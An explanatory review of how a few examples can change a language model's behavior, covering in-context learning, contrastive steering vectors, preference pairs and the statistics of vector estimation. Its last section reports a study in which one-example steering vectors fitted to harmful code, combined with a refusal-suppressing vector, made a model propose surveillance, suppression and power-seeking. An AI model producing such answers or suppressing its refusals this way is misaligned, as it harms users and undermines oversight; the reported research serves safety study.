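# How few examples can specify a behavioral change in a language model

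## What it means for a few examples to specify a behavior

A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. People who use or build these models often want to change how a model responds, for example to get shorter answers, fewer refusals, less flattery, or a particular person's writing style. Such a behavioral change shows up across many inputs and may be lasting or temporary. Researchers have produced such changes with a few dozen examples, a handful, and sometimes one. This is puzzling because a few examples always fit many different rules, and the person who supplied them usually had only one in mind.

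### Where examples enter the model

A language model is a neural network, made of simple units joined by weighted links. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard description, in which each unit's activation depends on the weighted sum of the activations that feed into it, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the inputs. Text enters as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers rewrites using the tokens before it. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The weights stay the same for every prompt, but the activations, the vectors inside the layers, exist only while the model processes a given text.

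Examples can change a model's behavior through the prompt, the activations or the weights. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers can also use the examples to compute a steering vector, which the software adds unchanged to the activations at run time. Fine-tuning trains the weights further on the examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs fewer computing resources, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed. Model editing makes a small, targeted change to the weights. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) picture a landscape in which fine-tuning reshapes the terrain, a prompt moves the starting point, and steering bends the path.

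These routes are more alike than the picture suggests. A prompt also works by changing activations, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a steering prompt as an intervention on the activations of the tokens after it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the other methods with one formula. A layer turns an incoming vector **h** into W**h** + **b**, where W is a grid of weights and **b** is a fixed offset. A local weight edit changes W and **b** directly, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to W, and a steering vector only shifts **b**. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, the full edit has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers, LoRA at rank 16 has about 131,000, and steering has 4,096. A steering vector therefore adds the same shift for every input at that layer, whereas a change to W can affect different inputs differently.

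### Kinds of example

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that shows the desired behavior. It does not indicate which features of the response matter or what a bad response would look like.

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked as better. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) created such pairs by having a model answer a prompt and then revise its answer to follow a user's comment, so that the two versions would differ mainly in the behavior the comment addressed. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

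Contrast pairs look similar but do a different job. They are two near-identical texts, one showing the behavior and one not, and the model need not train on either. The researcher runs both through the network, records the activations and subtracts. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), one text of each pair is a plain question and the other adds a user's incorrect suggestion. The steering direction at layer k is the average difference over questions q:

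v_k = average over q of [h_k(with suggestion) − h_k(plain)]

Subtraction removes what the two texts share, and averaging reduces the effect of quirks in single questions. Any other consistent difference between the two sides stays in the vector, including one prompt being longer than the other.

The goal is most explicit in an edit example. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a fragment of text, one or two possible continuations, and a loss function that specifies how the continuations' probabilities should change. The goal can be to raise the probability of "Port Louis" as the capital of Mauritius, lower that of "coldhearted" as a description of researchers, or make "he" and "she" equally likely after "The nurse said".

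### What a count leaves out

Ten contrast pairs and ten demonstrations are therefore not comparable amounts of data, and the count can also leave out other data a method used. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of few-shot learning on this basis. "True" few-shot learning uses only the few examples. "Tuned" few-shot learning also uses a larger held-out set to choose the prompt wording or the training settings. In "multi-distribution" few-shot learning, the system first learns from many other tasks, much as a personalization method might first train on other users.

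The difference was large on GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Perez and his co-authors chose prompts using only five examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than with the best prompt picked on held-out data. Their selection methods closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use held-out data to make such choices. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* selects both the layer and the strength of its steering vector on a held-out development set, so counting only the contrast pairs would leave out the examples in that set.

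A small number can also count only the human input and leave out machine-written training data. Stephan and colleagues start from one sentence of human feedback, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. For each such sentence, they assemble 960 prompts that resemble the relevant ones and 960 unrelated prompts, in addition to the preference pairs.

Repetition matters too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised a small mathematics model's score on the MATH500 test from 36.0 to 73.6 percent by training it on a single problem. They had first trained the model on a pool of 1,209 problems to rank the candidates. The main run then sampled 1,024 answers to the one problem at every step, for a total of more than a million before step 1,000. The ranking probably explains little of the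 gain, since almost every problem they tried alone improved the score by around 30 points, but the effect of the repeated attempts is harder to discount.

Even without hidden data, "an example" has no fixed size. Five emails contain far more text than fifty yes-or-no labels. Partly for this reason, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) offers its measure of learned information per example, per token and per trained parameter. To make a count useful, researchers need to report who or what wrote the examples, how often training reused them, and what other data they used to choose the training settings.

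### Three emails, many rules

Suppose someone gives a model three of their own emails, all polite, short and signed with initials, and asks it to write like them. The emails fit several readings equally well. The most obvious is that the person always writes this way, but the others imply different things about how the next email should look.

| Rule that fits all three emails | A detailed complaint to a landlord | A text message to a sister |
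|---|---|---|
| Every email is polite, short and signed with initials | Polite, short, initials | No change |
| Emails to colleagues are like this | No change | No change |
| Everything ends with initials; the length was an accident | As long as it needs to be, initials | Initials |
| All writing is polite and short; the signature was an accident | Polite, short, any signature | Polite, short |

The table shows only some of the rules that fit the examples. Each of the three features is either part of the rule or incidental, which gives seven combinations that include at least one feature. With four possible scopes (one recipient, colleagues, all email, all writing), there are 28 rules. Stranger rules also fit, such as using initials until next January and a full name after that. More emails will eliminate some candidates, but any finite set leaves rules that give the same result for every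 email seen so far and different results for the next one.

When several behaviors fit the examples equally well, something other than the examples has to determine which one the model learns. Griffiths and colleagues use the term inductive bias for whatever leads a learner to favor some solutions over others. They illustrate this with the string "1,2 -> 3". A learner who thinks of the number line might propose "3,4 -> 5" as another valid string, while a learner who matches characters might propose "3,4 -> 3".

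A learner with a stronger bias against a rule needs more examples to adopt it. Suppose that a person with no preference about length writes a short email half the time. Such a person would write three short ones in a row one time in eight, so three short emails favor the "always short" rule by 8 to 1. If the learner started out 20 to 1 against that rule, it is still 2.5 to 1 against after three emails, and it takes a fifth short email to make the rule more likely than not. This calculation assumes that the emails are independent. If they all answer simple scheduling questions, they would be short whether or not the writer followed the rule, and a hundred more like them would barely help. One long email signed with initials would rule out "always short."

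Language models behave as if they have such leanings. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested this with prompts in which two features, such as a review's sentiment and its topic, predicted the labels equally well. On tasks that compare two sentences, the original GPT-3 generally followed shallow features of the wording, while versions trained to follow instructions generalized more in line with the labels' intended meaning. Adding examples that fit only one interpretation could shift a model toward it, but this worked less well when the model was strongly biased toward the other.

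In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) looked for these leanings inside the model. They gave small base models, which have only been trained to predict the next token, lists of four words from a category such as birds or prime numbers, with no counterexamples, as in the email case. They then measured how the preceding words shifted the model's internal representation of the last one. A single linear transformation, applied to the average of the four words' vectors, predicted much of that shift and carried over to categories not used to fit it. They interpret this as the models reusing general knowledge of which features tend to matter, so that being a bird counts for more than having a vowel as the second letter. The order of the words also had a large effect, which no rule about categories would justify. The categories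 were familiar, so the result is weaker evidence about one person's odd habits.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) gave models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash five writing samples from one author and a summary of what to write. A separately trained classifier then tried to identify the author. For imitations of real Enron emails, it ranked the true author in its top five out of 150 candidates about 60 percent of the time, against 28 percent when the model was given no samples. Another classifier, which judged whether two texts shared an author, accepted about 96 percent of the imitated emails but only about 20 percent of the imitated blog posts. It also accepted 85 percent of the emails written without any samples, so the samples raised the rate for emails by only about 11 percentage points.

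Going from two samples to ten changed little. Choosing five samples on the same topic as the target cut the top-five rate for Enron from 69 to 36 percent on the subset used for this comparison. The paper attributes this to samples from a narrow cluster showing too little of the author's stylistic range. That fits the scheduling emails above, where adding similar examples doesn't narrow down the rule. The models in this experiment are well behind current ones, so the percentages are dated, but improving the model doesn't add information to the samples.

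### Four tests

If the examples fit more than one rule, a model's success on similar examples shows very little about which rule it learned. Four tests together show more, and the emails illustrate each of them.

The easiest test is whether the model succeeds on inputs similar to the examples, such as a request for another short scheduling email in the person's style. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ in kind from the examples, such as the complaint to the landlord. Hewitt and colleagues use only out-of-distribution tests. They train the model on a bare statement of a country's capital, then test it on a paragraph of prose that eventually calls for the capital's name. The model passes if it assigns the right name a probability of at least 20 percent. The threshold is this low because many other words could come next.

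Hard negatives are inputs that resemble the examples but on which the behavior should not change. For the emails, one would be a request to draft a message that somebody else will sign. For the capitals, Hewitt and his co-authors use paragraphs that call for a different city in the same country. Testing on hard negatives reveals failures that the other tests miss. When Stephan and colleagues put feedback into the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter model and told it to apply the feedback only where relevant, the model scored 0.68 for following the feedback on relevant prompts. On prompts where nothing should have changed, the average size of the change was 0.50.

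The remaining test is for damage to general ability. A model that has picked up the person's email style should still solve equations and summarize articles as well as it did before. Hewitt and his co-authors cap the rise in the edited model's average prediction error on ordinary text at a set fraction, from one part in a thousand down to one in a hundred thousand. Donoway and colleagues point out that learning a rule for a rare kind of input improves average performance only in proportion to how often that input occurs. Harm to rare inputs likewise affects the average only in proportion to their frequency. A model could become useless on one text in a million and stay within the strictest cap, so the cap has to be combined with hard negatives.

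### Evoking a behavior and teaching one

Despite these difficulties, a few examples often work, most likely because the model already had the behavior. A model that has read millions of polite emails can already write politely, so the examples only have to indicate which of its existing ways of writing to use. Researchers usually call this elicitation, which differs from teaching a behavior the model lacks. If the person's emails refer to projects by private code names, for example, three samples can teach the model only the names that appear in them.

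Donoway and colleagues give a simplified account of why evoking a behavior can take so few examples. If 1,024 candidate rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts the example that is observed, that example removes all ten bits of uncertainty, even if it is just a "yes". A yes-or-no answer yields at most one bit on average, but this one yields more because it was so unlikely. Their everyday case is the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies. One example shows which kind of reply is wanted without teaching any arithmetic.

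Experiments support this. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to real models and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on medical terms and their catalog codes. The model finished learning the pairs it already weakly associated by the tenth pass through the data, but continued learning the others through the twentieth. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a good instruction-follower. Even that many examples are a tiny amount of data compared with the text the model had already been trained on.

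Training on a single mathematics problem also looks like evocation. One of the problems that worked well for Wang and colleagues was to find a wind speed by computing the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. Before this training, the model already reached that value in 57.8 percent of its attempts, and the answer key gave 12.8. A problem the model could mostly solve, paired with a slightly wrong answer, is unlikely to have taught it much mathematics. Part of the gain came from fixing the format of its answers. A variant that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, still raised the MATH500 score by 27 points.

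It is difficult to tell beforehand whether a model lacks an ability or has it in dormant form, because a dormant ability can also score zero until somebody finds the right example. A failed attempt with three examples is therefore weak evidence that the ability is missing, and a successful one may reveal more about the model's earlier training than about the examples.

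## Steering vectors averaged from pairs of examples

Steering mostly has to work with abilities the model already has. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) first tried to make Llama 2 7B answer in Turkish, but found the model's Turkish too weak and switched to German. It made the vector with a variant of contrastive activation addition (CAA), a 2023 method that is still the usual baseline for newer steering methods.

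### From pairs to a vector

CAA grew out of Activation Addition, which used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. Its inventors tested it only on GPT-2-XL, and it worked for some behaviors and prompts but not others. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds and applied the method to Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

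Their pairs are questions with two answer options. In one typical question, the model can have 100 dollars after a week (option A) or 10 dollars right now (option B). To build a vector for preferring immediate rewards, the researcher makes two copies of the question and ends one with "B" and the other with "A". As with any contrast pair, the researcher runs both copies through the model and subtracts, here "B" minus "A", using the activations at the answer letter in one chosen layer. Averaging these differences over all n questions gives the steering vector:

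v = (1/n) × sum over i of [a(p_i, c_i⁺) − a(p_i, c_i⁻)]

Here p_i is the question, c_i⁺ and c_i⁻ are the answers with and without the behavior, and a(·) is the activation vector at the chosen layer. When the model later answers a user, the software adds λv to the activation at that layer at every position after the user's prompt. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behavior.

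The average of the differences equals the difference of the two averages, so the vector is the same however the researcher pairs the positive texts with the negative ones, as long as the same questions appear on both sides.

Panickssery and her co-authors chose the layer by testing every one with multipliers of −1 and 1. Layer 13 or one of its neighbors worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model. They made this choice using the same 50 held-out questions that they used to test the vectors, so CAA is what Perez and his co-authors call a "tuned" method. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of answers that accept human correction from 0.57 to 0.83, and a multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.45. The sycophancy vector, meant to make the model agree with users more, instead lowered its score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. Large multipliers made free-form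 text worse, so the researchers kept to a limited range.

### The vector as an estimate of a mean

More pairs help for the same reason that a poll of a thousand people is better than a poll of ten. Suppose that the difference from pair i is

d_i = μu + e_i

where u is a direction of length 1 that encodes the behavior, μ is the length of the signal that all pairs share, and e_i is noise from that particular question. The noise averages out to zero over many questions, and s² is its total variance, summed over all the coordinates. Averaging n independent differences leaves the signal μu untouched and cuts the variance of the noise to s²/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of the noise is at right angles to u, so by Pythagoras the average has a length of about √(μ² + s²/n). Its cosine with the true direction is therefore

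cos(v, u) ≈ 1/√(1 + s²/(nμ²))

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The following numbers illustrate a hypothetical case in which the noise in one difference is five times as long as the signal (s/μ = 5).

| Pairs averaged | Cosine with the true direction | Length of the average, in units of μ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
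| 100 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

A cosine of 0.20 is well above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. On average, a single pair also supplies the full signal, but with five times as much noise as signal. Whether steering works depends on how much of that noise the model can tolerate before its text becomes incoherent, which may be why Activation Addition worked some of the time.

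The formula also gives the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 4.3 × (s/μ)² pairs, which is 107 in the illustration. Doubling the noise ratio s/μ quadruples this number, so the number of pairs needed depends on the behavior.

All of this assumes that the errors are independent. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested what happens when they aren't by corrupting some of the 800 pairs used to compute each vector. Replacing pairs with random characters shortened the vector but barely changed its direction. Swapping the positive and negative labels also mostly shortened it, as one would expect, since reversed pairs cancel correct ones. If 20 percent of pairs are reversed, they cancel another 20 percent and leave 60 percent of the signal. A larger multiplier can make up for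 the lost length. Pairs that demonstrated another behavior did change the vector's direction, and steering then also pushed the model toward that behavior.

Steering still mostly worked when any of the three kinds of damage affected up to 10 or 20 percent of the pairs. Anderson and colleagues separately rotated the vector and found that steering weakened as the angle grew. The results varied a lot between their three trials, but they suggest that any direction within a fairly wide cone around the original works. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the ideal one may therefore steer about as well.

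Averaging doesn't remove errors that the pairs share. If 30 percent of the pairs show the wrong behavior, collecting ten times as many from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of the same biased direction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore filters the difference of means instead of enlarging the sample. It keeps only the part that lies in directions where the target texts vary a lot and unrelated classes of text vary little.

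### How quickly the vector settles

The most detailed measurements of the ratio s/μ for real behaviors come from a master's thesis, Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Braun applied CAA to 36 datasets of two-option questions, each about a different attitude or personality trait. He used Llama 2 7B Chat, already an old model by then, so that he could compare his results with earlier work.

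For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs, 25 for each size, and compared their vectors with the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. He used 250 pairs per vector in his other experiments.

The subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so they would converge to it even if the data were pure noise. Under the simple model above, the expected cosine between an n-pair subset and the full set of N pairs is about

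√[(1 + s²/(Nμ²)) / (1 + s²/(nμ²))]

With no shared signal, this reduces to √(n/N), which is 0.45 for 100 pairs out of 500 and 0.55 for 150, so overlap alone can't explain Braun's values. When there is a signal, the inflation is small. In the illustration with s/μ = 5, a 100-pair vector has a cosine of 0.89 with the true direction and 0.92 with the 500-pair vector.

The lengths of the differences provide a second check. The average vector is about as long as a typical difference when the differences point in the same direction, and shorter when they partly cancel. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. If a difference has length √(μ² + s²), those figures imply noise ratios of about 1.7 for the easiest datasets and at least 3.9 for the hardest. The formula then predicts cosines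 with the true direction of roughly 0.88 and 0.63 from ten pairs, and 0.99 and 0.93 from a hundred. These predictions are consistent with the curves Braun measured, including his finding that vectors for easily steered behaviors settle faster.

With fewer than a few dozen pairs, a steering vector depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the variation among vectors averaged from 5 to 30 pairs hid any difference between prompt formats. Vectors averaged from 200 to 500 pairs had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another, though large samples from one dataset also share some pairs, which would raise the similarity.

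### Agreement among the differences

A vector can converge with few examples and still steer badly. Braun measured how steering changed the model's raw scores for the two answers on 500 new questions per dataset. On average, the scores shifted in the intended direction, but steering made the wanted answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 percent in one dataset to 50 percent in another, and a random vector would give about 50 percent.

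The best predictor of whether steering would work on a dataset was how well the differences from individual pairs agreed. Braun measured this by taking the cosine between each difference and the averaged vector. Datasets with high cosines showed larger effects and fewer questions on which the effect went the wrong way. How cleanly the two groups of activations separated along the steering direction was also a good predictor.

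Part of this relationship could be trivial, because differences that point in different directions average to a short vector, which has a weak effect at a multiplier of 1. A larger multiplier would make up for the short length but would not correct a shift in the wrong direction. The link between agreement among the differences and the number of backward shifts is therefore more informative.

The pattern also holds in newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the positive and negative activations. This ratio is close to μ²/s² in the argument above, but its denominator also includes variation shared by the two halves of a pair, which subtraction would remove.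 The ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the model responded to each unit of the multiplier.

That measure of response again favors long vectors, so Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested the two parts of the ratio separately on the personality datasets. In five of the six models, the full ratio predicted success better than either part did. In artificial activations they built with a known behavioral direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely CAA recovered that direction. This supports the estimation argument, but the results for real models are correlational and all come from multiple-choice questions.

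Braun also tried to improve agreement by changing the training prompts. He tested six alternative formats that added an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, five worked examples, or both. Some of these formats left off the final answer. When the format had an instruction but no final answer, ten pairs were enough in most datasets to produce a vector with a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector. These formats therefore needed less than a tenth as many pairs to converge as the original format.

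Faster convergence didn't improve steering. No format clearly beat the others, and in each of the seven, 29 to 43 percent of the test questions moved the wrong way. Cosine similarities between vectors built from the same questions in different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so at least some formats were converging on quite different directions. Convergence was probably fast because the positive texts shared an instruction, so the vectors partly captured the effect of its wording. A vector can therefore converge without representing the intended behavior.

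### More pairs allow a stronger push

The number of pairs also affects how strongly a steering vector can be applied. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including double spacing, talking like a pirate, deception and imitating Marie Curie. A GPT-4.1 judge scored the answers for the target trait, coherence and relevance. As the vector's multiplier increased, the trait score usually rose to a peak and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout.

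With few examples, performance peaked at a low multiplier. More examples let it keep improving at higher multipliers, and the text also took a higher multiplier to break down. Bas and Novak conclude that about 10 examples capture the direction and that 100 or more reduce the noise enough for stronger steering. They plot this result only for the "vegan" persona, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the other 49 behaviors.

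The simple model predicts this pattern. A multiplier of λ pushes the activations by λμ in the direction of the behavior and by about λs/√n in irrelevant directions. In the illustration, the irrelevant push is 1.6 times as large as the useful one with 10 pairs and half as large with 100. If only the irrelevant push ruins the text, ten times as many pairs allow a multiplier about three times as high. But even a perfect vector would ruin the text with a large enough multiplier, because it would push the activations far outside their normal range.

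The same model explains a result that Bas and Novak present as counterintuitive. As they added examples, steering improved even though the raw difference between their positive and negative activations shrank. An average of a few noisy vectors is longer than an average of many because more of the noise remains in it. For the same reason, length alone is a poor measure of quality, and they found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the size of the difference and steering success across the 50 behaviors. This doesn't contradict Bhattarai and Alhanai, who divided the size of the difference by the noise.

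Each behavior had 200 examples, made by combining each of ten prompts with 20 questions. Five of the prompts encouraged the behavior and five discouraged it. Quirks in the prompts' wording therefore average out over only five prompts of each kind, while quirks in the questions average out over 20. Adding more questions would increase the number of examples without reducing the effect of the prompts' wording.

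Steering worked poorly on some targets, probably for reasons other than the amount of data. On personality traits, it scored 90.8 out of 100, against 87.9 for prompting the same model to behave the desired way, but on public figures it scored 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. The model evidently had enough information about these people to imitate them when prompted, but adding a constant vector did not bring it out, perhaps because imitating someone like Marie Curie requires different facts for each question.

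### The claim that 100 preference pairs suffice

*Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) introduces PALRS, which computes a steering vector from about 100 preference pairs. The method runs the preferred and rejected answers through the model without the question, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. It does this at different layers and token positions, then picks the vector that has the largest product with the average activation of the preferred answers. Finally, it rescales that vector to the length of this average activation, so a multiplier of 0.2 produces a steering vector one-fifth that length.

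PALRS was tested on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Vectors from 100 pairs of mathematics answers raised all five models' scores on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, improved from 0.72 to 0.82. Vectors from 100 pairs of programming answers raised scores on the HumanEval coding test, from 0.78 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.15 to 0.23 for Mistral 7B. Scores on five unrelated tests mostly changed little, although the 3-billion-parameter Llama lost about 3 percent on average with the mathematics vector.

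These results show that 100 pairs can be enough, but La Cava and Tagarelli never varied the number, so 20 might have worked as well, or 1,000 might have worked better. They also report the best configuration from a search over random seeds, token positions, layers and multipliers. They describe this as a search for effective subsets of the data, which suggests that the 100 pairs they used were unusually good. They tested on condensed versions of the benchmarks, and on a small test the best of many configurations will look good partly by luck.

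PALRS also beat DPO trained on the same 100 pairs, by an average of about 10 percent on GSM8K, and took roughly a tenth of the time. But DPO may have lost because its training changed the model very little. It made three passes over the pairs in batches of at least eight, which is fewer than 40 updates, at a low learning rate of 10⁻⁶. A more informative comparison would search over DPO's settings as thoroughly as over those of PALRS.

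### When the differences point in unrelated directions

The estimation argument assumes that all variation between pairs is noise around one true direction. Some of it is noise, such as differences in question topic or answer length. But the model may represent a behavior differently in different situations, in which case there is no single direction to estimate.

Suppose a model has four separate ways of flattering people, for their poems, politics, business plans and looks, and that these correspond to four equally long directions at right angles to one another. Averaging a balanced set of perfectly clean pairs gives a vector half as long as each direction, with a cosine of 0.5 to each, whether the set has four pairs or 4,000. When a user asks about a poem, three-quarters of the vector's squared length lies along the directions for the other kinds of flattery. With k such directions the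 cosine is 1/√k, so 25 of them lower it to 0.20. That is as low as the cosine for the single noisy pair in the illustration, but here more data won't raise it.

Directions that oppose each other are even worse, because they average to zero. The researcher still gets a vector, but it is only the remaining noise. Its length is about s/√n, so it shrinks as pairs are added. Some methods then rescale the vector to a standard length, so that adding it steers the model at full strength in a meaningless direction.

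Braun describes this as the difference between estimation error, which shrinks with more data, and approximation error, which comes from using too simple a method. His results suggest that approximation error matters more once there are a few hundred pairs. At 250 pairs the vectors had nearly stopped changing, but a third of the test questions still moved the wrong way. Some of those failures may come from the models' bias toward particular answer letters, though Braun notes that he found only a correlation.

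A better way of computing the direction might get more out of the same pairs. Braun trained classifiers that separated positive from negative activations almost perfectly, even in datasets that steered poorly. This is weaker evidence of an undiscovered good direction than it seems, because he had only 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With so few points, a flat boundary can nearly always separate any two groups, even if the labels are random. Fitting a vector directly to the model's outputs by gradient descent is a more serious alternative, but it still applies the same shift to every input.

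A small pilot sample can show whether the differences are noisy versions of one direction or fall into distinct groups. In the simple model, the average cosine between two differences is 1/(1 + s²/μ²), or about 0.25 for Braun's easiest datasets and 0.06 or less for his hardest. Thirty pairs give 435 such cosines, enough for a rough estimate. If the cosines are low but all positive, more pairs should make the vector more stable. If the differences form groups that are similar internally but not to each other, it makes more sense to compute a separate vector for each group, or to change the weights so that different inputs can get different shifts.

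## Steering vectors fitted to one example or a few dozen

CAA computes a steering vector from texts the model did not write, without checking how the vector affects the model's own answers. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, show the problem with a question from the CAA data about whether to keep newly found gold secret (option A) or tell the authorities (option B). They appended "A" to the question, added CAA's wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue. The model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the gold. CAA takes its activations at the answer letter, so they can be a poor predictor of what the model writes next.

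The alternative is to choose the vector by its effect on the output, which a researcher can do with a single example.

### Fitting a vector by gradient descent

The researcher picks a prompt x, a desired response y and a layer. The vector v starts at zero or at small random values, and the software adds it to the activations at that layer. The model then processes the prompt and the response together, which gives the probability of each response token. Calculus gives the gradient, which is how much a small change in each number in v would raise the total log-probability of the response. The software moves v slightly in that direction and repeats the process, while all the model's weights stay frozen. In symbols, the aim is

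v* = the v that maximizes the sum over t of log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1), v)

Fitting a steering vector avoids a source of noise in averaging. The difference from a single contrast pair includes many directions that have no effect on the output, and a fitted vector that starts at zero never moves along them. But the fitted vector can overfit, because it does move along directions that matter only for the particular response it is fitted to.

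Before CAA, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, fitted a separate vector for each of a set of sentences to make the smallest GPT-2 reproduce that sentence. When they added the vector at every position in a middle layer, the model reproduced the sentences perfectly, including ones up to 128 tokens long. When they added it at the embedding layer, before any processing, the overlap between the output and the original sentence scored only 34 out of 100. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, all eight random starting points led to a vector that worked. However, a vector that makes the model reproduce a sentence need not change how it answers anything else.

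### One piece of harmful code

*One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (Dunefsky, 2025) tested whether a vector fitted to one example has broader effects. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Other researchers had already produced it by fine-tuning models on insecure code.

Dunefsky used Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open model for programming. The prompt asked for a web server in Python, and the response already contained the harmless beginning of a program. He fitted four vectors, each to make the model more likely to continue with a different piece of harmful code. One piece deleted the server's files, another leaked its account data, and the other two let an outsider run commands on it. With these vectors alone, the model often refused to answer, so he paired each with a second vector that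 made refusals less likely.

He then asked the steered model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled 150 to 200 answers to each. Another open model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored the answers for alignment and coherence. Dunefsky removed refusals and incoherent answers. Of the remaining answers, far more had low alignment scores with the four vectors than with no steering or with the second vector alone.

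He also counted telltale words in the first 100 unfiltered answers to each question. The columns give the code that each vector was fitted to.

| Question and word | File deletion | Data leak | Running commands | Remote shell | Second vector only | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World ruler: "surveil" | 2 | 27 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| World ruler: "suppress" | 3 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
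| One wish: "power" | 11 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Dinner guests: "Hitler" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick money: "scam" | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gender roles: "nurturing" | 2 | 33 | 26 | 7 | 26 | 0 |

The first four rows are good evidence of a broad effect, since those words never appeared without a harmful-code vector. The last row is not good evidence, because the second vector alone produced "nurturing" just as often. Word counts also don't show whether an answer proposes surveillance or condemns it. The choice of example mattered, since the file-deletion vector hardly affected the answers about ruling the world.

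Most of the counts are well below 100, and Dunefsky notes that the vectors made harmful answers more likely without making every answer harmful. Because the second vector was present in all four conditions, the results don't show what the harmful-code vectors would do without it. Dunefsky also saw no sign of a broad effect with less obviously malicious code, which he attributes to this model being worse than GPT-4o at recognizing malicious code.

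The scores also depend on the judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts misalignment scores for identical outputs. The paper's benchmark compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, a control that Dunefsky's experiment lacks. Fitting a vector to equally improbable but harmless code would show how much of the effect comes from forcing the model toward any unlikely text.

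One-example vectors may also have constructive uses. *Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty* trained vectors on a single sample to make a model's answers more honest. Comparing these with its ordinary answers helped a judge model detect manipulation.

### What the four vectors share

The four vectors had pairwise cosines between 0.217 and 0.374, with a median of 0.272. Chance would give only about 0.01 in this space of 5,120 dimensions, so the overlap is real. But the vectors would be nearly parallel if the model had one direction for misalignment and each fit found it.

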